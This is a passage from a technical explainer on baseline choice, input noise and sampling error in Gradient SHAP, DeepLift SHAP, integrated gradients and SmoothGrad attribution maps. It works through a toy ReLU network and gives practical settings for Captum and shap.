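Each method has a different best baseline. For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the all-zero baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubles the result. The other two methods follow different paths from baseline to image. The paper presents the spectral method as its own contribution, so there is reason for some caution about its lead, but the differences within the first row don't depend on that comparison.

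*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines for another variant of integrated gradients and concludes that their effects depend on the network and are not systematic. The ranking also depends on the measure of map quality. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, a baseline that permutes windows of the image ranks first of the twelve on one measure and last on the other two. The constant-colour baselines give nearly identical results on this network, with deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538. The large gap between zero and mean colour on ResNet18 may therefore not carry over to other networks and methods.

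Other recent proposals combine several baselines. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) starts from a default pool of six: a black image, a white image, the photo's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of uniform noise. It weights each baseline by a fitness score. The weights define a new baseline distribution, so if they vary from photo to photo, two maps made from the same pool show attributions relative to different distributions.

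Liu and colleagues build baselines by copying random patches of the photo into a default image, so that each baseline represents a set of present pixels in the Shapley formula. They then average integrated gradients over these baselines. In the toy network with default image A, half the baselines would be (0, 0), a quarter (2, 0) and a quarter (0, 2). The average attribution is (0.75, 1), which gives x₁ about 43% of the credit. This is closer to the exact share of 25% than the 50% from ordinary integrated gradients, but most of the bias remains.

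### Whether pixel-removal tests can rank baselines

Most of these results rely on deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Both tests need replacement values, and choosing these is the same problem as choosing a baseline.

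In a linear network, a deletion test is exactly circular when it replaces pixels with the map's own baseline. Replacing a pixel's value xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. This is also the pixel's score when r is the baseline, so the map ranks pixels in the best possible order for that test. Suppose two pixels have weights of 1 and 2 and values of 0.9 and 0.5. With a black baseline (0), their scores are 0.9 and 1, so the second pixel ranks first. With a mid-grey baseline (0.5), their scores are 0.4 and 0, so the first pixel ranks first. Each map therefore does better than the other on the deletion test that uses its own baseline colour.

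Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for whole attribution methods. For linear models, integrated gradients is among the optimal methods if the deletion test sets pixels to zero, while the plain gradient is optimal if the test adds uniform noise. They also ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods, using ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed considerably depending on which values replaced the deleted pixels. The blurred baseline's good result in the 2020 blurring test fits this pattern. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether a uniform noise baseline would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

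Picard and colleagues found that insertion tests produced much more stable rankings across 11 types of replacement. However, an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. When they measured how far each image was from the training data in the network's representation, about 80% of the insertion score came from images well outside that data. The stable ranking may mostly reflect how quickly each method's map turns a strange image back into a familiar one.

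Better replacement values would help, but Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least natural images. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map highlights the snow. The generative model then replaces it with more snow, so the classifier's output hardly falls and the map gets a poor score even though it is correct.

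Their solution is to optimise an image until the activations just before the network's last layer are close to zero. This image achieved a better trade-off than the standard replacements, but the optimisation may not find the best one, and each network needs its own. The image is still one particular baseline, so a test that uses it would presumably favour maps that use it too.

Another option is to remove the top pixels from all the training and test images, train a new network and measure how much accuracy drops. This way, the network being tested was trained on images with missing pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this can also penalise a correct map. If two features are highly correlated and the original network uses only the first, a correct map gives the second no credit. But when the first is removed, the retrained network can use the second and lose hardly any accuracy.

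Removal tests are more useful after someone has chosen a baseline distribution. They could then compare Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP with the same pool of baseline images, replacing removed pixels with the corresponding pixels of images from the pool and averaging the network's outputs. That average is v(S), where S is the set of remaining pixels and v is the function that defines the exact random-baseline Shapley values. The test would show which method's ranking better matches the network's behaviour under that definition of absence, but not whether the definition is right.

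## What noise on the input changes

Noise images can serve as the baselines that a photo is compared with. Gradient SHAP can also add Gaussian noise to the photo itself, through a separate setting named `stdevs` in Captum and `local_smoothing` in shap. Raising this setting changes the image being explained without changing the baselines.

### Where the noise enters

In Captum, each draw uses the noisy copy x + ε twice, once to find a point on the line and once in the difference from the baseline. The score of pixel i in one draw is

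$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x + \varepsilon - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is an ordinary noise-free draw for the image x + ε. With many draws, the result approaches the average of the expected-gradients maps of all the noisy copies, and its scores sum to

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[f(x + \varepsilon)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[f(x')]$$

If a network's score for "fireboat" is 12 on a clean photo but averages 9 on noisy copies, and the average baseline output is 1, the noisy map distributes 8 points among the pixels instead of 11. The convergence delta doesn't show this 3-point drop, because Captum compares each draw with the output for its own noisy copy. To measure the drop, one can run the network on a few dozen noisy copies and compare their average output with the clean output.

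The TensorFlow code from shap in *背景知识* also keeps the noise in both places, but a small Go library by plexusone adds noise to the interpolated points instead. In Captum, the noise at a point on the line is αε, so it shrinks to zero at the baseline, while in the Go library it has the same strength everywhere. The same noise level can therefore give different maps in the two programs, even after infinitely many draws.

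### Noise on the toy network

To keep the arithmetic exact, the noise here affects only x₁ and is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The noisy copies of the image (2, 2) are then (2.5, 2) and (1.5, 2).

On the line from baseline A to (2.5, 2), both ReLUs are on for α above 4/9, so each average gradient is 5/9 and the scores are (1.389, 1.111). On the line to (1.5, 2), the first ReLU switches on at α = 2/3 and the second at α = 1/2, so the scores are (0.5, 1). The noise changes how the total is divided between the pixels, with average scores of (0.944, 1.056) compared with (1, 1) without noise. The total is still 2 because the outputs for the two noisy copies, 2.5 and 1.5, average to the output for the clean image.

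Noise of ±1.5 changes the total as well. The copies are (3.5, 2) and (0.5, 2), with outputs of 3.5 and 1. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 0.5 takes it past the point where the first ReLU switches off, so the output falls by only 1, while raising x₁ to 3.5 adds the full 1.5. The average output rises from 2 to 2.25. (Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 would give about 2.23.)

| Noise on x₁ | Average output on the copies | Map after very many draws | Typical error of x₁'s score, 200 draws |
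|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.061 |
| ±0.5 | 2 | (0.472, 1.528) | 0.069 |
| ±1.5 | 2.25 | (0.682, 1.568) | 0.110 |

The maps in this table average over baselines A and B. More draws bring an estimate closer to the map in its own row, so they can't remove either shift.

Noise also removes the guarantee that a pixel matching its baseline scores zero. With baseline B, where x₁ is already 2, noise of ±0.5 gives x₁ a score of 0.5 in half the draws and −0.5 in the other half, so its average score is still zero. With noise of ±1.5, the scores are 1.5 and, on average, −1, so the overall average is 0.25. For a smooth network and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a pixel that matches its baseline scores, on average, roughly σ²/2 times the second derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. Gaussian baselines centred on the photo produce the same curvature term with the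 opposite sign.

### Two effects on sampling error

Noise smooths out abrupt changes in the gradient. The gradient of ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at x = 0.99 and 1 at x = 1.01. These gradients become about 0.49 and 0.51 when averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Averaging over noisy copies of the input can help a plain gradient map a lot, because that map takes its gradient at a single point. It can help Gradient SHAP less, since the random baselines and path positions already spread the gradients over many points. The added noise helps Gradient SHAP mainly close to the image, where the lines from all the baselines meet. It spreads out the draws with α near 1, which would otherwise land in almost the same place whatever their baseline, so that a local irregularity in the gradient could survive the averaging.

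The drawback is an extra random term. Writing g for the gradient in one draw, the score is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,g + \varepsilon_i\,g$$

and the second part is mostly chance. If a pixel differs from its baseline by 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the second part is typically four times as large as the first. Averaging 50 draws with a steady gradient still leaves a random error of more than half the pixel's correct score. Pixels close to their baseline values suffer most from this.

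In a linear network, the gradient has no abrupt changes to smooth, so noise only adds error. Noise of ±1.5 also nearly doubles the toy network's sampling error. Noise may help or hurt a deep network, depending on how erratic its gradients are near the image. A user can test this by making several maps with different seeds at each noise level, keeping the number of draws the same.

### Where the idea comes from

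In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of adding noise to clean up plain gradient maps, which often highlight pixels that seem scattered at random. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over distances too small to matter. They illustrated this by moving from one image to a copy with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which people could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

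SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M\bigl(x + \varepsilon^{(j)}\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon^{(j)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where M is the map for a single image. Smilkov and colleagues expressed σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values. Using 50 copies per map and an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, they found that noise of 10% to 20% made the maps clearer while keeping the structure of the image. They added that the best level depends on the image. With the noise at 10%, more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

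These numbers are a reasonable starting point for plain gradient maps, but they don't carry over directly to Gradient SHAP. Fifty copies averaged out only the noise, while Gradient SHAP's draws must also average over baselines and path positions. The test was also visual, and Smilkov and colleagues displayed their ImageNet maps as absolute values, with the brightest pixels capped at about the 99th percentile. A map displayed this way can look stable while its signed scores are still changing.

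They also looked at 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. Smoothing integrated gradients in the same way also made those maps look better. Of their experiments, this is the closest to Gradient SHAP with noise.

### Cleaner maps and more faithful ones

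Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might be central to the network's decision. In that case, a smoother map would look better but be less accurate.

For example, suppose a network's output depends on one pixel. The output is 1 when the pixel's value is 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 at 0.4 and 0.6. If the pixel is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline, its score without noise is 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves the pixel's value out of this range in most copies, and the score drops to about 0.2. A real network that relies on a faint watermark or a fine texture could behave similarly.

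In the toy network, smoothing can also move a score toward or away from the exact random-baseline Shapley value, which is 0.25 for x₁. Noise of ±0.5 moves Gradient SHAP's score for x₁ from 0.5 to 0.472, slightly closer, but noise of ±1.5 moves it to 0.682.

Later work has focused more on explaining the smoothing than on settling this question. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a theoretical framework for why adding noise to the input reduces noise in the attribution map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that SmoothGrad also adds its own noise, because many noisy copies contain values outside the valid pixel range. It measures this "inherent noise" by the probability of leaving the range, and reports that it reaches 12.62%. This figure is plausible, because if brightness values were spread evenly, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the range would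 push about 12% of them outside it.

Software guides often make stronger claims. Captum's README presents NoiseTunnel as a way to "smooth and improve the quality" of attributions. In its example, averaging integrated gradients over four noisy copies of each input, with a noise level of only 0.02, changes the first feature's score for the first input from −0.59 to −0.46, while the convergence deltas stay below one millionth. One of the four copies probably crossed the nearby point where a ReLU switches on, which reduces the feature's score in that copy to zero.

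*XAI Methods* (Erdem, 2022) also describes NoiseTunnel as improving accuracy, but its evidence is a set of maps of one photo of a dingo, made by applying NoiseTunnel to integrated gradients on ResNet18 with ten noisy copies. The averaged map showed more edges than the original. Two variants, one using the mean of the squared scores and the other the variance of the scores, looked even cleaner but lost some of the dog's tail. Both variants discard the signs of the scores, so completeness no longer applies.

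The pixel-removal test suggested earlier for comparing Gradient SHAP with DeepLift SHAP could also compare maps made with and without noise, as long as it removes pixels from the clean image. Without such test results for the network in question, the default of no noise seems better, because the scores then divide up the output for the actual image.

### Noise and pixel scale

The effect of a given noise level depends on the scale of the pixels, because the software adds the noise to the input values as the user supplies them. Many ImageNet networks expect inputs normalised by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The normalised values span a range of about 4.4.

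| Pixel values passed to the software | Setting for 15% noise | Noise at a setting of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 38 | 0.4% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 100% |
| −1 to 1 | 0.3 | 50% |
| ImageNet-normalised | 0.66 | 23% |

NoiseTunnel's default of 1.0 is therefore slightly above SmoothGrad's suggested range for normalised images, but it would wreck images scaled from 0 to 1.

SHAP's PyTorch tutorial for VGG16 sets `local_smoothing` to 0.5. This adds noise of about 11% of the pixel range, because the tutorial normalises the images before passing them to the explainer. According to a comment in the code, the noise has to be rescaled because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, which wrongly suggests noise of 50%. Someone who copied the setting to a network whose inputs do lie between 0 and 1 would get more than four times as much noise as in the tutorial.

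The Keras version of the tutorial, SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet*, passes the activations of a hidden layer to the explainer instead of the images. The explainer then adds any smoothing noise to the activations, whose scale is unrelated to brightness. These activations are never negative because they have been through a ReLU, but the noise makes some of them negative.

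Without noise, normalising before the explainer gives the same attributions as normalising inside the network. For pixel values from 0 to 1, dividing a channel by its standard deviation enlarges the difference from the baseline and shrinks the gradient by the same factor, so their product stays the same. With noise, the attributions match only if the user converts the noise level too. Normalising inside the network is often simpler, because the noise level is then in ordinary pixel units and every channel gets the same noise in those units. Captum accepts a separate noise level for each input array but not for each channel, which could matter for satellite images whose channels have very different spreads.

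Neither library's sampling code clips the noisy values to the valid range, so a black pixel falls below black in half of all copies. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping the noisy images within the range from 0 to 1. Clipping would do this, but it makes the noise lopsided. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a clipped black pixel averages 0.08, so black areas of the photo are a little lighter in the copies.

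### Adding noise to DeepLift SHAP

DeepLift SHAP has no noise setting. In principle, NoiseTunnel can wrap it, as it can any of Captum's attribution methods, but the two classes handle baselines differently. NoiseTunnel expands the baselines to go with the noisy copies, while DeepLiftShap pairs every copy with every baseline it receives. If NoiseTunnel randomly draws one baseline for each of 50 copies, DeepLiftShap turns them into 2,500 pairs. If random drawing is off, which is the default, a set of baselines that differs in size from the batch of images may not work.

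It is safer to make the noisy copies by hand, pass them to DeepLiftShap as a batch with the original pool, and average the maps. Twenty copies and 50 baselines make 1,000 pairs. Wrapping plain DeepLift in NoiseTunnel with `draw_baseline_from_distrib` set to `True` takes less compute, because each noisy copy gets only one random baseline. This has the same average, but it brings back the variation from randomly drawn baselines that DeepLift SHAP avoids for a fixed pool.

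DeepLIFT probably needs smoothing less than gradient methods, because it mostly uses differences between two runs of the network instead of gradients at single points. On the toy network, noise of ±0.5 changes the DeepLift SHAP map only from (0.333, 1.667) to (0.343, 1.657). This moves x₁'s score slightly further from its exact value of 0.25, whereas the same noise moved Gradient SHAP's score closer.

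## How many baselines and repeats a stable map needs

Two people can explain the same image with the same network, baseline distribution and noise level and still get different maps. Gradient SHAP uses a randomly selected pool of baselines, and each draw then uses a random baseline from that pool, a random path position and a random noise pattern. Taking more draws averages out only the randomness within the draws. DeepLift SHAP makes no draws, so all its sampling error comes from the selection of the pool.

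### The variance of one pixel's score

Two quantities determine how much a pixel's Gradient SHAP score varies from run to run:

- V_b, the variance between baselines. Each baseline has an average score for the pixel, taken over all path positions and noise patterns. V_b is the variance of these averages across the baseline distribution.
- V_w, the variance within baselines. This is how much a single draw's score varies when the baseline stays the same but the path position and noise change, averaged over all baselines.

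Suppose a pool contains m randomly sampled baselines, and the software draws from it n times with replacement. As n grows, the score approaches the pool's average. That average is the mean of m independent values, so its variance across pools is V_b/m.

With a finite number of draws, the score also scatters around the pool's average. The m baselines in a pool differ among themselves slightly less than baselines in the whole distribution do, and their expected variance is (1 − 1/m)V_b. (A pool of one baseline has no variance at all.) Each draw adds V_w to this, and averaging n draws divides the sum by n. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

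$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{V_b}{m} + \frac{\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)V_b + V_w}{n}$$

The fraction V_b/m is the pool term and the rest is the draw term. More draws shrink only the draw term.

DeepLift SHAP uses every baseline in the pool exactly once and has no path positions, so its variance is V_b/m. Here V_b is the variance of the DeepLIFT scores across baselines, which generally differs from the V_b of Gradient SHAP.

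The pool term applies only if the pool represents a larger distribution. If a radiologist picks 40 healthy scans and wants a comparison with exactly those 40, the pool is the whole baseline distribution and the pool term is zero.

### Pool size and draws on the toy network

With baseline A, a draw gives x₁ a score of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the average and variance are both 1. With baseline B, the score is always 0, so both are 0. The two baselines are equally likely, so the variance of their averages, V_b, is 0.25. The mean of their variances, V_w, is 0.5.

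The table shows the standard deviation of x₁'s score, whose expected value is 0.5.

| Pool | 5 draws | 200 draws | 20,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, always both | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| 20 random baselines | 0.40 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| 100 random baselines | 0.39 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 random baselines | 0.39 | 0.063 | 0.017 |

With five draws, the size of the pool hardly matters. With a random pool of 20, going from 200 to 20,000 draws takes a hundred times as much computation and reduces the error by only 12%. A pool of 20 rarely contains exactly ten copies of each baseline. If it contains 13 copies of A, the score converges to 0.65 instead of 0.5 as the number of draws grows.

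Repeating the calculation with a new seed but the same pool doesn't reveal this error. With 20 baselines and 20,000 draws, the repeated scores would differ by less than 0.01 or so, but the typical error is 0.112, about 18 times the standard deviation that such a test would show. The variances that shap's GradientExplainer can return have the same limitation, because they come from draws on a single pool.

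For DeepLift SHAP, x₁ scores 0.667 with A and 0 with B, so V_b is 0.111. The typical error is 0.075 with 20 random baselines and 0.033 with 100.

DeepLift SHAP with 100 baselines sends as many images through the network as Gradient SHAP with 200 draws. On the toy network, Gradient SHAP would need about 675 draws to reach an error of 0.033, even with an unlimited pool. DeepLift SHAP's advantage depends on the network and applies only to sampling error, not bias.

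### Dividing a budget between baselines and draws

Gradient SHAP's computing time depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the size of the baseline pool, so a small pool saves very little time. If the pool has as many baselines as there are draws, the error of x₁ is about 15% larger than with an unlimited pool. With ten times as many baselines as draws, it is less than 2% larger.

In practice, memory limits the number of baselines per call. A thousand colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take about 600 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Someone without that much memory to spare can make several calls, each with a new random pool, and average the maps. Averaging ten calls with 100 new baselines each gives the same pool term as one call with 1,000.

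A pilot run of 200 gradients can show which term dominates. It makes two draws with each of 100 random baselines, using independent path positions. Half the average squared difference between the paired scores estimates V_w, and the covariance of the pairs estimates V_b. These estimates will be rough for any single pixel but much steadier when averaged over the whole map.

### The advice to use 100 or 1,000 baselines

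SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer recommends 100 or 1,000 random baselines for "good" and "very good" estimates, respectively. The reason it gives is that the variance falls roughly as 1/√N for N baselines. That is the rate for the standard error, which is the square root of the variance; the variance falls as 1/N. Going from 100 to 1,000 baselines therefore divides the variance by 10 and the typical error by about 3.2.

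The advice refers to estimates of the expected output, and a single pixel's score can be much harder to estimate. In the toy network, the DeepLift SHAP score of x₁ has a relative error of 10% with 100 baselines and 3% with 1,000, which fits the documentation's description well. The error is much larger for a pixel that is black in the photo and in 98% of the baselines. If the pixel gets the same score from each of the other 2%, its relative error is 70% with 100 baselines and 22% with 1,000. In about 13% of random pools of 100, the pixel is black in every baseline, so it scores exactly zero.

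### A test on intensive-care data

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured how DeepExplainer's results depend on the pool of baselines. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, to predict whether a patient would die. For each pool size tested, from 100 to 1,000 baselines, they sampled 100 pools from the training data and used each one to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 admissions.

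They measured the variance of each variable's absolute score across the 100 pools and summed it over the admissions. They also ranked the variables by overall importance, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared the rankings from different pools using two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of variables that appear in a given quarter of both rankings, divided by the number that appear in that quarter of either. BLEU, a stricter measure from machine translation, is based on pairs of variables that are next to each other in the same order in both rankings. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings.

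| Baselines | Variance for age | BLEU | BLEU, second quarter | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.432 | 0.269 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.557 | 0.387 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.644 | 0.476 | 0.924 |

The variances clearly contradict the 1/√N rule, which predicts a fall by a factor of 3.2 between 100 and 1,000 baselines. The variance for age fell by a factor of almost 14. Across the 21 variables, the median factor was 13 and the smallest was about 5, for heart rate. Most of the factors are larger than the 10 that the formula predicts, perhaps because a few extreme baselines make variances hard to estimate from 100 pools. Between 500 and 1,000 baselines, the variance for age halved almost exactly, as the formula predicts.

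With 100 baselines, the score for age typically deviated by about 0.11, a substantial error for a model whose output is a probability between 0 and 1. This figure comes from a total variance of 153.31 across 13,476 admissions. With 1,000 baselines, the typical deviation was about 0.03.

The rankings were least stable for variables of middling importance. With 100 baselines, the BLEU score was 0.478 for the most important quarter of the variables and 0.619 for the least important, but 0.269 and 0.360 for the two quarters in between. Even these scores overstate the agreement, because the score takes the fourth root of the fraction of matching pairs, so one match out of four gives 0.71. With only five or six variables in a quarter, an average of 0.269 implies that at least 60% of the comparisons had no matching pair in the second quarter.

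Rankings based on thousands of patients were still so unstable because all the patients in a run shared one pool. Averaging over patients reduces the effect of differences between them, but not an error that the pool introduces into every explanation. Averaging attribution maps over a whole test set has the same problem if all the maps use one small pool.

Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a pilot with 100 baselines, then using the largest pool that the user's computing time allows. They note that they tested only one dataset and one model. The rate of 1/N should carry over to images, but the sizes of the errors won't, because a table of 21 medical variables is very different from a photograph.

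### Pool sizes in other studies

Image studies have used pools of similar sizes. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* explains a skin-lesion classifier using GradientExplainer with 50 baselines, and describes 50 to 100 as established practice that gives stable estimates. Its baselines cover all seven lesion classes so that the most common class doesn't dominate. Sampling each class in proportion to its frequency would reduce sampling error without changing the map that the method converges to, but giving rare classes a larger share changes that map because it changes the baseline distribution.

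*Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* calibrates the pool size to the model, in this case a port surveillance network that chooses actions from images. For each candidate size, it builds 100 random pools of training images and computes a set of Gradient SHAP attributions from each. This is a better test than rerunning one pool with different seeds, because it includes the variation between pools.

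Results from other kinds of data support using more than a few dozen baselines. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which deals with radiotherapy for breast cancer, explanations from separate pools of 30 cases had an average rank correlation of only 0.592, and two lists of the ten most important attributes shared about six on average. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* redrew the pool ten times at each of five sizes and compared the five most important features. Their average overlap rose from 0.776 with 25 baselines to 0.869 with 100. It rose by only 0.013 more with 200 and fell with 500. The drop is probably due to chance, since there were only ten pools of each size. *Using Attribution Sequence Alignment to Interpret Deep Learning Models*, a study of genetic sequences, chose 100 baselines after weighing computing time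 against variation in the scores.

Erion and colleagues tested convergence on synthetic data with 60 features. They compared expected gradients from different numbers of draws with a reference calculated from 1,000 draws, and judged the scores well converged at 100 to 200. The variance formula doesn't include the number of features, so a photo with 150,000 values doesn't necessarily need more draws for each score. But the gradients of a deep image classifier are often much more erratic than those of a small network on synthetic data, which makes V_w larger relative to the scores.

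A reasonable starting point for one image is 200 draws from at least 1,000 baselines for Gradient SHAP, or 100 baselines for DeepLift SHAP, repeated about ten times with a new pool of baselines each time. Comparing the repeats shows whether these numbers are enough, and averaging their maps gives a better map than any single repeat.

### Reducing the error at the same cost

GradientShap and GradientExplainer choose every path position independently. A program can instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and pick one random position in each. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) describes this technique, called stratified sampling, for a different problem. The average remains correct, and the variance is never higher than with independent sampling. It is lower if the expected value differs between bins.

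With a fixed pool of baselines, a program can use each one equally often instead of drawing them at random. With a large random pool, it can sample without replacement. The variance is then (V_b + V_w)/n whatever the size of the pool, the same as if it drew a fresh baseline every time.

For the toy network with A and B as a fixed pool, 200 gradients give these errors for x₁:

| Sampling scheme | Typical error |
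|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.061 |
| 100 draws from each baseline | 0.050 |
| One draw in each of 200 path bins | 0.050 |
| Both, with baselines and bins paired at random | 0.035 |
| 100 path bins for each baseline separately | 0 |

The error in the last row is zero only because, in this example, the gradient on the line from A switches on exactly at the boundary between two bins. With 101 bins per baseline, the error would be about 0.005, still ten times smaller than with independent positions.

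With a large pool, giving each baseline many path positions leaves fewer gradients for new baselines, but two positions per baseline may still be better than one. If sampling one position in each half of the path removed all the variance within baselines, as it does in the toy network, the total variance with n gradients would be 2V_b/n instead of (V_b + V_w)/n, which is lower whenever V_w is larger than V_b. For x₁ it lowers the variance by a third. Neither GradientShap nor GradientExplainer has a setting for sampling each half separately, but the sampling loop is short enough to write by hand.

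#### Clustering the baselines

Another approach is to cluster the available images and pick one representative from each group, so that the pool of baselines covers the variety in the data. A k-means cluster centre is an average of images, which for photos is usually a blur that resembles no real baseline. K-medoids clustering avoids this by choosing an actual image from each group.

The other problem, which affects both methods, is that a pool with one image per cluster gives large and small clusters equal weight. If 90% of the toy baselines were A and 10% were B, the correct expected-gradients score for x₁ would be 0.9. A pool with one representative of each would give 0.5, and more draws wouldn't correct the error. The pool therefore needs extra copies of the images that represent large clusters.

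#### Compressing the baseline set

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) instead selects baselines by kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small subset on which the averages of smooth functions nearly match those on the full dataset. An attribution map is an average over baselines, so if a pixel's score changes smoothly from one baseline to another, a subset that preserves such averages should also preserve the score. Baniecki and colleagues prove a related bound for the average output with some features held fixed, which is the v(S) in the Shapley formula. This bound is for the worst case, so the experiments are more informative about the likely benefit.

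Their subsets contained roughly the square root of the number of available images, about 130 out of 17,500 for MNIST's handwritten digits. For every baseline they computed integrated gradients with 50 steps, which removes almost all the variation from path positions. They repeated each selection 33 times and measured the average absolute error against scores from a much larger set of baselines.

| Dataset | Reduction in error compared with random baselines | Equivalent increase in random baselines |
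|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35% | 2.4 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 1.6 times |

The last column is calculated from the square-root rule. Baniecki and colleagues report needing two to three times fewer baselines, a slightly larger saving than the rule gives for CIFAR-10. The errors also varied less between repeats. K-medoids clustering had higher errors because, they say, it didn't consistently match the data distribution better than random sampling.

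These are good results for little extra work, since compressing 20,000 points to 128 took less than a second. But the networks were small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and no convolutions, and the gain was smallest for the colour photos of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Baniecki and colleagues compressed 50,000 images using features from ResNet-18 and showed that the subset matched the full set well, but they didn't measure the errors of any attribution maps. Two images with similar ResNet-18 features could still give quite different pixel scores, so the benefit for large classifiers is uncertain.

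For Gradient SHAP, compression is useful mainly when memory limits the pool, because the pool term is already small if thousands of baselines fit in memory. DeepLift SHAP should benefit more, because every baseline it uses takes computing time and the pool is its only source of sampling error.

### Pixel scores, ranks and region totals

Whether a map is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. Halving the typical error of a single pixel's score takes four times as many draws and baselines. Pixels with small scores usually have the largest relative errors.

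The number of draws needed for a stable ranking depends on the gaps between scores. In the toy network, the ranking becomes reliable with far fewer draws than the scores need, because x₂ scores at least as high as x₁ in every draw. With both baselines in the pool and five draws, x₂ ranks first in 97% of runs and ties in the rest, although the typical error of x₁'s score is still 0.39.

In a photo with 50,000 pixels, the gaps between scores are tiny and the reverse is more likely. If two pixels should score 0.010 and 0.009, and each has an independent error of 0.005, they come out in the wrong order 44% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 135 times as many draws and baselines. A complete ranking of the pixels is therefore rarely attainable, but the set of the top 10% stabilizes sooner because only pixels near the cut-off move in and out. Closely spaced scores may also explain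 why Yuan and colleagues found the middle of their rankings least stable.

Totals over a region can settle faster than single pixels, since some of the errors cancel. Suppose each pixel in a 20 by 20 patch has a correct score of 0.01 and an error of 0.05. The error is too large for any single pixel to be readable, but the patch should total 4, and if the errors are independent, the error of that total is only 1. If the errors of any two pixels have a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 6.4, more than the total itself. Gradient SHAP's errors are correlated across pixels, so finding a region's error requires summing its scores in each of several maps and comparing the totals.

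### When to stop

In principle, a formula could fix the number of draws in advance. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality for this. They study averages of maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to DeepLIFT. If a score always lies between z_l and z_u, then

$$n = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

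draws are enough to keep the error of the average below t with probability 1 − δ. For x₁, whose scores lie between 0 and 2, an error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes 738 draws. The true variance shows that about 290 are enough. Covering all 150,528 scores of a colour image at once, with the same range and tolerance, would take about 3,100. The inequality also requires independent draws, so it doesn't cover the error from a small random pool. Above all, it needs the range of the scores, which is seldom known for a deep network. Measuring the variation between repeated maps is more practical:

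1. Decide what the map is for, such as comparing two regions or finding the top 10% of pixels, and how much error is acceptable.
2. Make ten maps, each with a new seed and a newly sampled pool.
3. Compute the quantity of interest in each map, and take the standard deviation of the ten results.
4. Divide it by √10 to get the typical error of the average map.
5. If the error is too large, divide it by the acceptable error and square the result. This is the factor by which the number of maps has to grow.
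6. Use the average of all the maps, including the first ten.

With pools of 20 baselines and 200 draws per map, the x₁ scores from ten toy maps would have a standard deviation of about 0.127, so their average would have an error of about 0.04. Reducing this error to 0.02 would take about 40 such maps. Increasing each pool to 1,000 baselines would achieve the same reduction with ten maps and no extra gradients.

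A set of top pixels has no standard deviation, but one can measure its stability by splitting the ten maps into two groups of five, averaging each group, and counting the top pixels that the two averages share. This overlap slightly understates the stability of the average of all ten maps, which is less noisy than either half. It should also be compared with chance, since two random selections of 10% of the pixels share a tenth of their members on average. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) similarly compares disagreement between repeated runs with what randomised models would produce. It also finds that high confidence in a prediction doesn't guarantee consistent explanations, so confident classifications need the test too.

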